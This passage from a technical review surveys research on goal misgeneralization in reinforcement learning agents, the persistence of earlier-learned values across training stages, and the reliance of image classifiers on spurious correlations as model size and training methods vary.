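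Another option is to choose levels by *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score, citing Rutherford and colleagues' finding that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with it. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails. The CoinRun agent got 59% of moved coins, mostly by accident, so those levels would score close to the maximum on average. Levels where an agent never reached the cheese would score zero, even though it needed to train on them. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no one had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization as of 2025.

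### Training for longer

Longer training also exposes an agent to more distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended random sampling from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, with three runs for each setting. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At smaller shares, longer training helped less, and even the longest runs did not match most of the regret-based methods at 200 million steps. Those methods took about twice as much computing time per step, far too little to explain the difference.

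*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that may explain why rare levels take so long to have an effect. The researchers trained the same kind of network on a simplified Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls. Even when they placed the cheese at random in 60% of levels, the agents usually went through a long corner-seeking stage. At first the agents moved up or left at random. Then they headed for the top left, taking the cheese if it was on a shortest path there. Later, and fairly suddenly, they started going straight to the cheese wherever it was.

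In their theory, an idealized learner weighs a policy's regret against its complexity, λ, which they measure by how precisely the network's weights have to be set. A simpler policy with more regret can win as long as

(n / log n) × ΔG < Δλ

where n is the amount of experience, ΔG is the extra regret of the simpler policy, and Δλ is the extra complexity of the better one. The theory therefore gives simplicity more influence than a tie-breaker would have, because a simple policy can beat one that earns more.

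Elliott and colleagues estimated λ at about 126 for the corner-seeking stage and 329 for the final one, a difference of about 203. If corner-seeking has an extra regret of 0.1, the better policy is favored once n reaches about 20,000. If distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the extra regret falls to about 0.01 and n has to reach about 250,000. These figures don't predict real training times, since Elliott and colleagues say that it is still unknown exactly how their idealized learner relates to ordinary training. But if the pattern holds, an agent needs more than ten times as much experience when distinguishing levels are ten times rarer. The 1.5-billion-step runs in Cheese on a Dish were only 7.5 times the usual length, so they may have been too short to show a slow recovery at the smaller shares of distinguishing levels.

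### What has to be true of the levels and the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that the regret-based methods assume the agent can train on distinguishing levels once the program has found them, and that the reward is right on those levels. If every level available before deployment is ordinary, they suggest other approaches, such as the agent that asks an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

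The assumption about reward may be harder to meet, because designers are least likely to have checked the reward function in unusual situations. If that function wrongly rewarded collecting surplus keys, an agent that sensibly left them alone would have high measured regret, and the program would keep choosing levels that trained it to collect them.

The researchers expect their approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because such systems should be better at finding or constructing levels with high regret. The extra capability would go into choosing the training data rather than, as in the hopeful view, into the network that learns from it. They did not test this expectation, and a better search would still depend on an accurate measure of regret.

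### When training leaves the goal open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas, on training without any distinguishing levels, applies to any goal.

A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if they have exactly the same optimal policies under every training condition. Suppose also that, under some other condition, every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does very badly on the intended one. The lemma is that a training method that might produce any of the agents that are optimal in training might then produce one that misgeneralizes.

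The proof uses a hypothetical agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly in every possible situation. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal, because the two goals have the same optimal policies there, so the training method cannot rule it out. In other situations, it does very badly on the intended goal.

This agent has enough capacity to model its environment correctly and always act optimally, but it does so for the wrong goal. Enlarging its network would add no information about which goal the designers meant.

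The lemma assumes that training could produce any agent that is optimal in training. Real training is biased toward some of these agents, so a larger network might still change which goal the agent learns, as in CoinRun. But the lemma gives no reason to expect that goal to be the intended one.

A single distinguishing level is enough to remove the ambiguity in this strict sense, because a policy that fails on it is no longer optimal. But by the first theorem, that policy can still be nearly optimal, and training usually produces only nearly optimal policies.

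## Agents trained on one goal and then another

In the experiments with distinguishing levels, the agents trained on a mix of ordinary and distinguishing levels. But developers often train a system in stages, each with a different goal. A later stage also adds variety, though only after the agent has learned to value something.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to that earlier value. They trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then had them choose between two objects at a time.

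### What the second goal leaves behind

Each maze was a newly generated 8×8 grid containing one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. Their main analysis used all 108 agents, 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage.

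In the test, each agent played 100 episodes with each of 276 pairs of objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. The difference between two objects' scores sets the odds that the agent chooses one over the other. Leaving out near-ties, scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in training required this.

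Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Koch and colleagues' agent, trained on a yellow gem, had followed colour instead, so the bias seems to depend on the network and the images.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and had also come to value crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them. No blue diamond appeared in the second stage, so the agent lost nothing by continuing to value it.

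Agents whose goals had included more different features also pursued more kinds of object. In this experiment, more variety widened what the agents valued.

The outcome was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Going for red things already worked, so the agent had little to learn about crosses. In some of these runs, the agent's reward didn't even drop when the goal changed.

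### Ten numbers in place of a network

Brown and Young developed a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. It replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten latent values and simulates training on those.

The method describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The latent values w determine the object's value:

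v = φ · Sw

S is a table of numbers, the same for all agents, that sets how readily each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted chance that the agent reaches a first is

exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. To simulate a training stage, the method adjusts w in 100 steps to increase p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted chance of reaching the goal, and h(p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is one half. The entropy term keeps the goal's value from growing without limit, so it settles at 1/τ. A second stage starts from the latent values that the first one produced.

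Brown and Young then fitted the 57 numbers in S, τ and the starting value of w so that the predicted choices matched the real ones as closely as possible. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a goal's value settles at about 1.43.

If the maze contains only the goal, a stage changes the value of any other object by

(1/τ − v_g) × K(φ′, φ_g) / K(φ_g, φ_g)

where v_g is the goal's value before the stage, φ′ and φ_g describe the other object and the goal, and K measures their similarity using SSᵀ. A stage therefore adds only what the goal still lacks. The table applies this formula to the fitted numbers, assuming that all values start at zero and that each stage runs until the goal's value settles.

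| Training goals | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | −0.08 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on a red diamond, the simulated agent already values a red cross at 0.60. Training on the red cross then has to add only 0.83, and part of that goes to red. Crosses end up with a value of 0.36, compared with 0.97 when the red cross is the only goal. When the order is reversed, crosses gain their value before red's value is established, and they keep most of it.

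The real agents showed the same order effect. When the two goals shared a feature, crosses were often worth much less to an agent that encountered them in the second stage rather than the first. The order made little difference when the goals shared no features.

The second row of the table shows the old value persisting. A blue diamond is worth 1.30 and a red cross, the latest training goal, is worth 1.43, so the formula predicts that the agent will reach the blue diamond first in 41% of episodes and the red cross first in only 47%.

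### How good are the predictions?

Across all 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second object in the maze, the method correctly predicted the direction of preference in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the chance of reaching neither object. The average prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. Even when they fitted the method only to one-stage agents, its error on the two-stage agents was 0.185.

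A version that considered only the last goal did much worse, with an error of 0.204, which is further evidence that early values persist. But a version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full method. The order does have an effect, but it accounts for little of the overall variation. Brown and Young didn't train any agents on both goals at once, so we can't conclude that doing so would give the same result.

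The method gives every feature the same value in every maze. Its success suggests that this is a good approximation for these agents, but the test mazes included no cue that should have changed an object's value. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one training algorithm, with one random seed per agent, so they can't show whether a larger network would keep less of the old value.

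### Adding an object that earns nothing

The additional 190 agents trained with a *distractor*, an object that gave no reward, in at least one stage. An agent that goes to a distractor wastes steps, so training can now count against its features. In the simulation, each training step changes w in proportion to

(1 − p_g) Sᵀφ_g − p_d Sᵀφ_d

where p_g and p_d are the chances of reaching the goal and the distractor. Suppose the agent from the second row of the table now trains with the blue diamond as a distractor. The step raises the red cross with a weight of 0.53 and lowers the blue diamond with a weight of 0.41. As the agent stops choosing the blue diamond, p_d approaches zero and so does the downward pressure. Without a distractor there is no such term, and an old value can fall only through the small effects that features have on one another.

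When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the others with an error of 0.154, so the real agents probably changed in much this way. Brown and Young don't report how much distractors lowered old values on average.

A maze with the old goal as a distractor works like a distinguishing level. But in the simulation, the distractor lowers the value of blue and of diamonds everywhere, including in mazes where the blue diamond is still the goal, so the agent doesn't learn when the old value applies.

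### Opinions that survive later training

Language models also go through several training stages, and researchers have found that the opinions these models express persist in a similar way. These opinions are values in the everyday sense, not forecasts of reward.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training. The first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, largely set its opinions. The next stage, which used pairs of answers with one marked as better, barely changed those opinions. In two widely used datasets of such pairs, the better and worse answers differed mostly in style and seldom in opinion, so training did not penalize the model's existing opinions, much as a leftover preference does not reduce a maze agent's reward when there is no distractor.

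Bhatia and colleagues then made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on such pairs, now shifted the model's opinions, though only partway when they started on the side opposite the preferred answers. PPO hardly changed them, probably because it included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A lack of counterexamples only partly explains why early preferences last, because the training method can also matter. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained eleven copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican survey answers. A second round of imitation on a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven to an even split. When the second round used DPO instead, a balanced mixture left the models close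 to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

### In blocks or mixed together

*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) compared training a small network on two rules one after the other with training it on both at once. The network learned from labelled examples, each with a blurred spot and a cue for which rule to apply. One rule sorted spots by horizontal position and the other by vertical position.

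When Flesch and colleagues mixed the two tasks during training, the network learned both perfectly. About 20% of its hidden units became specific to one task, in effect forming context-gated features. When they trained it on one task and then the other, no such units formed, and the network didn't use the cue and applied the second rule to both tasks. The researchers explain that it didn't need the cue to solve either task alone.

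The old rule disappeared here because the second block gave the same spots new labels. In Brown and Young's mazes without distractors, the old value stayed because nothing contradicted it. In both experiments, nothing in the sequential training encouraged the network to learn when the old rule or value applied.

An agent could make the same mistake with keys. Suppose it trains in mazes with chests, then in mazes without any, where fetching keys only wastes time. In the second stage, it might learn that keys are worthless everywhere. If the two kinds of maze were mixed in training, it would do better by checking for chests.

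### Ten sets of tasks in a row

A training sequence can also be highly varied at every stage. For *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built *Banyan*, a game in which an agent moves around a 6×6 grid and combines or transforms objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the goal but not the recipe. Agents trained with PPO on ten sets of tasks in turn, with 100 million steps on each set. Each set had n of the longest recipes and n wall layouts, with n between 1 and 256, so the most varied sets had 65,536 combinations of recipe and layout.

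The more varied the sets were, the less an agent's success rate fell when it moved to a new one. With the most varied sets, it started each new set at about the success rate it had reached on the previous one. In a separate experiment with two sets, Seth and colleagues used an algorithm that picks actions by their estimated value. More variety in the first set led to smaller errors in those estimates at the start of the second. This result supports the hopeful view more directly than game scores do, because it concerns the value estimates themselves.

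Over ten sets, however, too much variety held back later learning. With n at 16, success at the end of training on a set rose from about 69% on the first set to 94% on the tenth. With n at 256, it was 79% on the third set and 81% on the tenth. Meanwhile, success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% by the end of the sequence, although the agent had not trained on it again. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agent kept improving at what all the sets had in common but became worse at learning what was specific to a new one, perhaps because of the features it had learned first.

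The training budget was the same for every n, so the agent practiced each combination far less when n was 256. This may explain part of the plateau. But less practice alone wouldn't explain why the agent ended up better at the first set than at the one it had just trained on.

Larger networks didn't remove the plateau. Seth and colleagues tried 16 combinations of widths, with up to 2,048 units in the memory and 8,192 in the layers that lead to the actor and critic. At every size, the agents learned least over the sequence when variety was highest. A transformer also plateaued, as did agents that periodically retrained on earlier sets.

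The objects in Banyan are means to an end, unlike those in Brown and Young's mazes, where every goal object earned reward directly. But Banyan doesn't test whether an agent values an object only where it is useful, because every object on the grid at the start belongs to the recipe, and the agent earns 0.1 the first time it picks each one up. An agent that valued every object it saw would therefore lose no reward.

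## Image classifiers: whether excess capacity worsens reliance on a spurious cue

In the key, maze and coin experiments, researchers changed the training data but mostly left network size alone. Studies of image classifiers have varied size directly. A classifier learns from labelled pictures instead of reward, but it can make a similar mistake by relying on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general.

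### The error that an average hides

Two image datasets recur in this work. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, Waterbirds, which consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land.

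The other dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to say whether each person is blond. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men, so gender is a misleading cue to hair colour.

A classifier that used only the background would have an average error of 5% on the Waterbirds training images, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land. Its *worst-group error*, the error rate in the group it classifies least accurately, would therefore be 100%. A group is one combination of answer and cue, such as waterbirds on land.

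### Larger models did worse, on one condition

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, measured worst-group error as they enlarged models until they were *overparameterized*, meaning large enough to fit every training example exactly, and beyond. For CelebA, they raised the width of a ten-layer convolutional network from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and trained a simple classifier on those features. The Waterbirds result therefore shows the effect of enlarging the classifier, not the pretrained network.

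In the main experiments they also *upweighted* the rare groups, multiplying each example's contribution to the training loss so that every group counted equally. One waterbird on land then counted as much as 62 landbirds on land.

| Worst-group error on new images | CelebA, best small model | CelebA, large models | Waterbirds, best small model | Waterbirds, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare groups upweighted | 25.6% | over 60% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
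| No upweighting | over 50% | over 50% | around 44% | around 44% |

Extra capacity greatly increased worst-group error when upweighting was used, even though average error fell as the models grew. Worst-group error was high at every model size without upweighting, so extra capacity could not make it much worse.

In the experiment, upweighting the rare groups made small models much better on those groups, but large models lost most or all of that benefit. People often cite the result without mentioning the upweighting. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024), for instance, describes it as a finding about training without any correction for imbalance.

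### Memorizing the exceptions

The large models made no training errors on the rare groups, but they did worst on new images from the smallest groups. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that these models used the spurious cue for the majority and memorized each exception.

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 bird images, 950 have a background that matches the bird and 50 don't. A classifier can always read the background correctly, but the bird's shape misleads it in 10% of images, whatever the background. A small model can't memorize any images, so it has to classify by either background or shape and accept the errors. A large model can follow either rule and memorize every image that the rule gets wrong. The table compares the two rules under three ways of training.

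| Training method | Small model's training error: background rule | Small model's training error: bird rule | Images a large model must memorize: background rule | Images a large model must memorize: bird rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% | 50 | 100 |
| Mismatched images upweighted to half the total | 50% | 10% | 50 | 100 |
| All but 50 matching images discarded | 50% | 10% | 50 | 10 |

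If training favours the rule that leaves less to memorize, this example reproduces the pattern in the experiments. Under ordinary training, both models use the background. Upweighting raises the small model's loss under the background rule enough that it switches to the bird. Upweighting doesn't affect the large model, because it has no training errors for the weights to multiply, and the background rule still leaves it only 50 images to memorize, compared with 100 for the bird rule. On new images with a mismatched background, the large model is always wrong, while the bird rule would be wrong only 10% of the time.

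Discarding data works because it changes how many images the model must memorize. With 50 images of each kind, the background rule still leaves 50 exceptions to memorize, but the bird rule now leaves only 10.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier that sees the right feature, the cue, and a large number of random noise features. The noise differs from image to image, so the classifier can use it to fit one image without affecting the others. When such a classifier can fit everything, training without regularization (a penalty on large weights) leads towards the smallest weights that separate the examples by a fixed margin, and upweighting doesn't change which weights those are. For some positive constants a, b and c, the squared size of the weights is

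- at most a + b × (number of exceptions) for the best classifier that uses only the cue
- at least c × (total number of examples) for any classifier that uses only the right feature

When exceptions are rare enough, relying on the cue requires smaller weights, so training leads to a classifier that relies on it. The theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two-thirds for the overparameterized classifier and less than a quarter for one without noise features. It assumes that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the cue, a far more lopsided split than in Waterbirds. In simulations where 90% of examples followed the cue, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the large ones levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were the same size, the large models did better than all the small ones.

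*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence of memorization inside a network trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three channels changed accuracy on the rare groups' training images by up to 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for the common groups. Accuracy on new images from the rare groups stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the channels stored particular training images. But this network had left many exceptions unmemorized. It correctly classified only 48% of its training images of landbirds on water and 70% of those of waterbirds on land, so it isn't a clean example of a model that fits all its training data.

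### Discarding data, or stopping early

Sagawa and colleagues tested the toy table's third method on real data, cutting every group to the size of the smallest. This left only 3.4% of the CelebA training images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds images. Larger models now had lower worst-group error. On CelebA it fell to 15.1%, lower than for any upweighted model trained on the full data. Average error was higher, though, at 11.1%, compared with 4.6% for a large model trained in the ordinary way on all the images.

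A large network can also do well on rare groups without discarding any training data, if something stops it from fitting every example. The earlier study by Sagawa and colleagues used a 50-layer network and a method that always trains hardest on the group with the highest loss. The network's worst-group error on CelebA was 58.9% when it was trained until it fitted every example, 11.7% when training was stopped early, and 13.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights. So the harm comes from using spare capacity to memorize, which a large network doesn't have to do. Size may still matter somewhat, because in the 2020 experiments the best upweighted CelebA model was small even under a strong penalty.

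### Larger models under ordinary training

The groups are usually unknown, so upweighting isn't an option. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested size under ordinary training, varying the depth and width of several kinds of network. They also tested MultiNLI, a language task in which a model classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue to contradiction.

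Increasing network size never noticeably raised worst-group error, and it made no difference for networks trained from scratch. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had about 18% less worst-group error than an 18-layer one.

The result from Pham and colleagues mostly agrees with the 2020 result, although the two are sometimes presented as opposites. Sagawa and colleagues had also found no harm from size without upweighting. A larger network that does no worse than a smaller one can still have a high error rate. Pham and colleagues list a worst-group error of about 61% on Waterbirds among their results for ordinary training, against 15% for the method that concentrates on the worst group.

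It is also unclear whether the larger pretrained models relied less on the cue. An appendix to *AGRO* (2022), a paper on finding error-prone groups automatically, reports that better pretrained models improved both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but left the gap between the two unchanged. This could happen if the models became better at understanding sentences but kept the same bias towards negation words.

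LaBonte and colleagues found that the benefit of size depends on balancing the classes, for example by training on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, which requires no group labels. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points when they fitted all the training data and by up to 40 points when they didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing size made no difference to worst-group accuracy or lowered it.

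The suitable method depended on the dataset. On CelebA, upweighting the rarer class worked at first, but performance collapsed as training continued. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the few blond men. Discarding images of non-blond people avoided the collapse. But on Waterbirds, discarding images of landbirds also removed most of the rare images of landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

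### The right feature with too little weight

A classifier that relies on the background may never have learned to recognise birds, or it may recognise them but give the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which was true by removing the background. A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group error of 26.2% on ordinary test images but only 6.3% when the birds appeared on plain grey. For a network that had never seen a mismatched background, the error fell from 61.6% to 6%, so both networks could recognise the birds well.

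The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group error fell from 25.1% to 7.1% on Waterbirds and from 53.1% to 11.7% on CelebA. Average accuracy dropped by about 4 points on both datasets because the cue helps on typical images.

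Much of the ability to recognise birds may have come from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted only the last layer of a pretrained network to balanced images and got a worst-group error of 11.8%, although the network's features had never been trained on Waterbirds. They warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of what a network learns. On their other datasets, training improved the features.

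Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. The bottom half always determined the answer. When the top digit matched the answer in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost fully. When the top digit always matched, this still worked if the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. So a network may fail to learn the right feature properly if the cue is perfectly reliable and much simpler, as the coin's position was in CoinRun.

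Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA. Models with higher average accuracy had lower worst-group error once they were given a new last layer. With the original last layer, the link was much weaker. Many Waterbirds models had a worst-group error of about 80% regardless of their average accuracy, and the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, 49%, came from a model with far from the highest average accuracy. The more accurate models had learned better features, but ordinary training did not reliably give those features enough weight.

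Retraining the last layer doesn't always stop a model from relying on a spurious cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that on medical images it could improve performance on the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to the cue (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

### A theory for ordinary training

The 2020 theory was about upweighting. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) developed one for ordinary training. Its measure of reliance on the cue is the covariance between an input's original label and the model's output after the input is altered. In effect, the alteration replaces the boat in a picture of a boat on blue water with an unrelated object and leaves the water unchanged. The covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

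They first analysed linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. With more examples than parameters and no penalty, the model doesn't learn the cue on average. A moderate penalty improves predictions on new data of the same kind, but it also increases reliance on the cue. Under their assumptions, the λ that gives the best predictions lies in the range where reliance still rises as λ grows. Tuning λ for the best ordinary test score would therefore increase reliance on the cue. Reliance also tends to be higher for a simple cue, meaning one whose variation is concentrated in a few directions, such as a uniformly blue background.

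They then showed that a model with a very large number p of random features makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with penalty

λ̃ = 2d × (A/n + Bλ/p)

where n is the number of examples, 2d is the number of inputs, and A and B are constants that depend on the type of unit. Even if λ is zero, the term with A remains, so the large model acts as if it had a penalty and picks up the cue. Making it still larger changes almost nothing, because p appears only in the other term.

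Strong penalties helped rare groups only when training concentrated on the worst group, so that finding need not conflict with this theory. Under ordinary training, the strong penalty in the 2019 study raised worst-group error on Waterbirds from 40% to 78.7%, a change in the direction that Bombari and Mondelli's result would suggest.

The theory fits small models less well. It predicts that they can ignore the cue, but small models did badly on the rare groups in the 2020 experiments. A likely reason is that the theory assumes the right feature contains all the information about the label that the cue does. In the toy example, the background adds information whenever the bird is hard to recognise, so using it helps even a small model.

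### Models pretrained on billions of images

Many current image models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, and people use them without further training. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used CelebA and UrbanCars, where a model has to identify the type of car despite two misleading cues: the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

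The table gives rank correlations with performance, where 1 means a higher value always goes with a better result. The first column is accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

| | ImageNet, average | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, but on UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average for the larger models, but because the split was so even, it is safer to conclude that size had no consistent effect.

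Training data made more difference. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 21.3% worst-group error on UrbanCars, compared with 45.9% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering. That claim is too strong if the two averages cover different model designs, but their matched comparisons also favoured filtered data.

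*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading cues from realistic questions about images and reports that even the best of 15 large vision-language models often relied on them. Training on artificial examples that broke some of these correlations also helped with cues the training hadn't covered. This gives some support to the view that varied training data can remove correlations nobody has listed, although the models' overall performance fell.

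### From labelled images to value estimates

An agent's critic can memorize too, as the CoinRun critic apparently did when it trained on only 100 levels. If a fixed set of levels included a few with surplus keys, a large critic could learn that keys are always valuable and memorize those few levels as exceptions. Memorizing exceptions is harder when the agent keeps meeting new levels, because memorizing one level doesn't reduce the error on the next. The harm that Sagawa and colleagues found in large models trained with upweighting should therefore be smaller for agents with an unlimited supply of levels. Methods that replay a limited buffer of difficult levels could bring the harm back, because they repeat the same exceptions many times.

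But fresh levels don't solve the problem that small models had under ordinary training, where exceptions were too rare to outweigh the benefit of the cue. For example, some cheese-seeking agents stayed uncorrected when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. Memorization probably doesn't explain this, because the program kept generating new levels.

The remedies are also harder to apply to agents. Upweighting or discarding a group, or building a balanced set for a new last layer, requires knowing which examples are exceptions. Nobody labels an agent's experience this way, and a critic predicts a number, so there are no classes to balance as LaBonte and colleagues did. Choosing levels by regret is a substitute for labels, but in the key game it failed when the program had to estimate the regret.

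Retraining the last layer might also help less with keys than with Waterbirds. A Waterbirds classifier needs to use one feature and ignore another, so new weights are enough. The value of another key depends on how the number of keys compares with the number of chests, which no weighted sum of the two counts can capture. Retraining the critic's last layer would help only if an earlier layer already computed that comparison, which is unlikely in an agent that has never encountered a surplus key.

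## Why shared features are learned before context-specific ones

Many of the Waterbirds classifiers could recognise the birds but still relied on the background. Similarly, an agent might learn either a plain rule that works almost everywhere, such as "keys are valuable", or a conditional rule that works everywhere. Several groups have studied which kind of rule networks learn first, often using networks simple enough for them to calculate the answer.

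Simplicity bias, the tendency to find simple solutions first, is often an advantage. A large network could memorize its training examples, but a bias towards simple rules helps explain why it usually finds a rule that also works on new examples. The bias is harmful when the simple rule isn't the one the designers wanted.

### A simple feature next to a complex one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020; not the group behind the shield experiments) built datasets in which each input has one simple feature and at least one complex one. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the two classes. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative examples from −1 to −0.1. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the classes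 alternate across five bands of values.

In one dataset, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image.

To find out which feature a trained network used, they shuffled one feature's values across the test examples, which broke its link with the answer. The table gives the networks' scores after this shuffling, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

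| Dataset | Simple feature shuffled | Complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 linear feature, 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 1 5-slab, 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. They could learn the others, since they reached 100% accuracy on the slabs when the simple feature was missing. One of the image networks classified 95.4% of the cars and trucks correctly from the photographs alone.

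Larger networks did no better. A network with 2,000 hidden units ignored 249 complex features when a single linear feature was available. Changing the optimizer, penalizing large weights and averaging several networks didn't help either. Even networks that initially relied on a slab feature came to rely at least partly on the linear feature after further training.

In these datasets the simple feature is always right, so a network loses no accuracy by ignoring the others, just as an agent in ordinary CoinRun loses no reward by always running right. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues therefore made a harder test, in which the linear feature was uninformative in 10% of examples. A network using only that feature could now reach 95% accuracy, while one using any single 7-slab feature, of which there were 49, could still reach 100%. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or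 300 units and picked the best of 180 training settings for each.

Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9% at every size, and it fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear feature. Training accuracy was at least 98.4%. The networks had memorized most of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that would have explained all of them. But a threefold range of widths is too narrow to rule out a benefit from much larger networks.

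The networks may also have learned more than their answers showed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same digit-and-photograph task generally do respond to the photograph, if one looks only at the strongest components of what they have learned.

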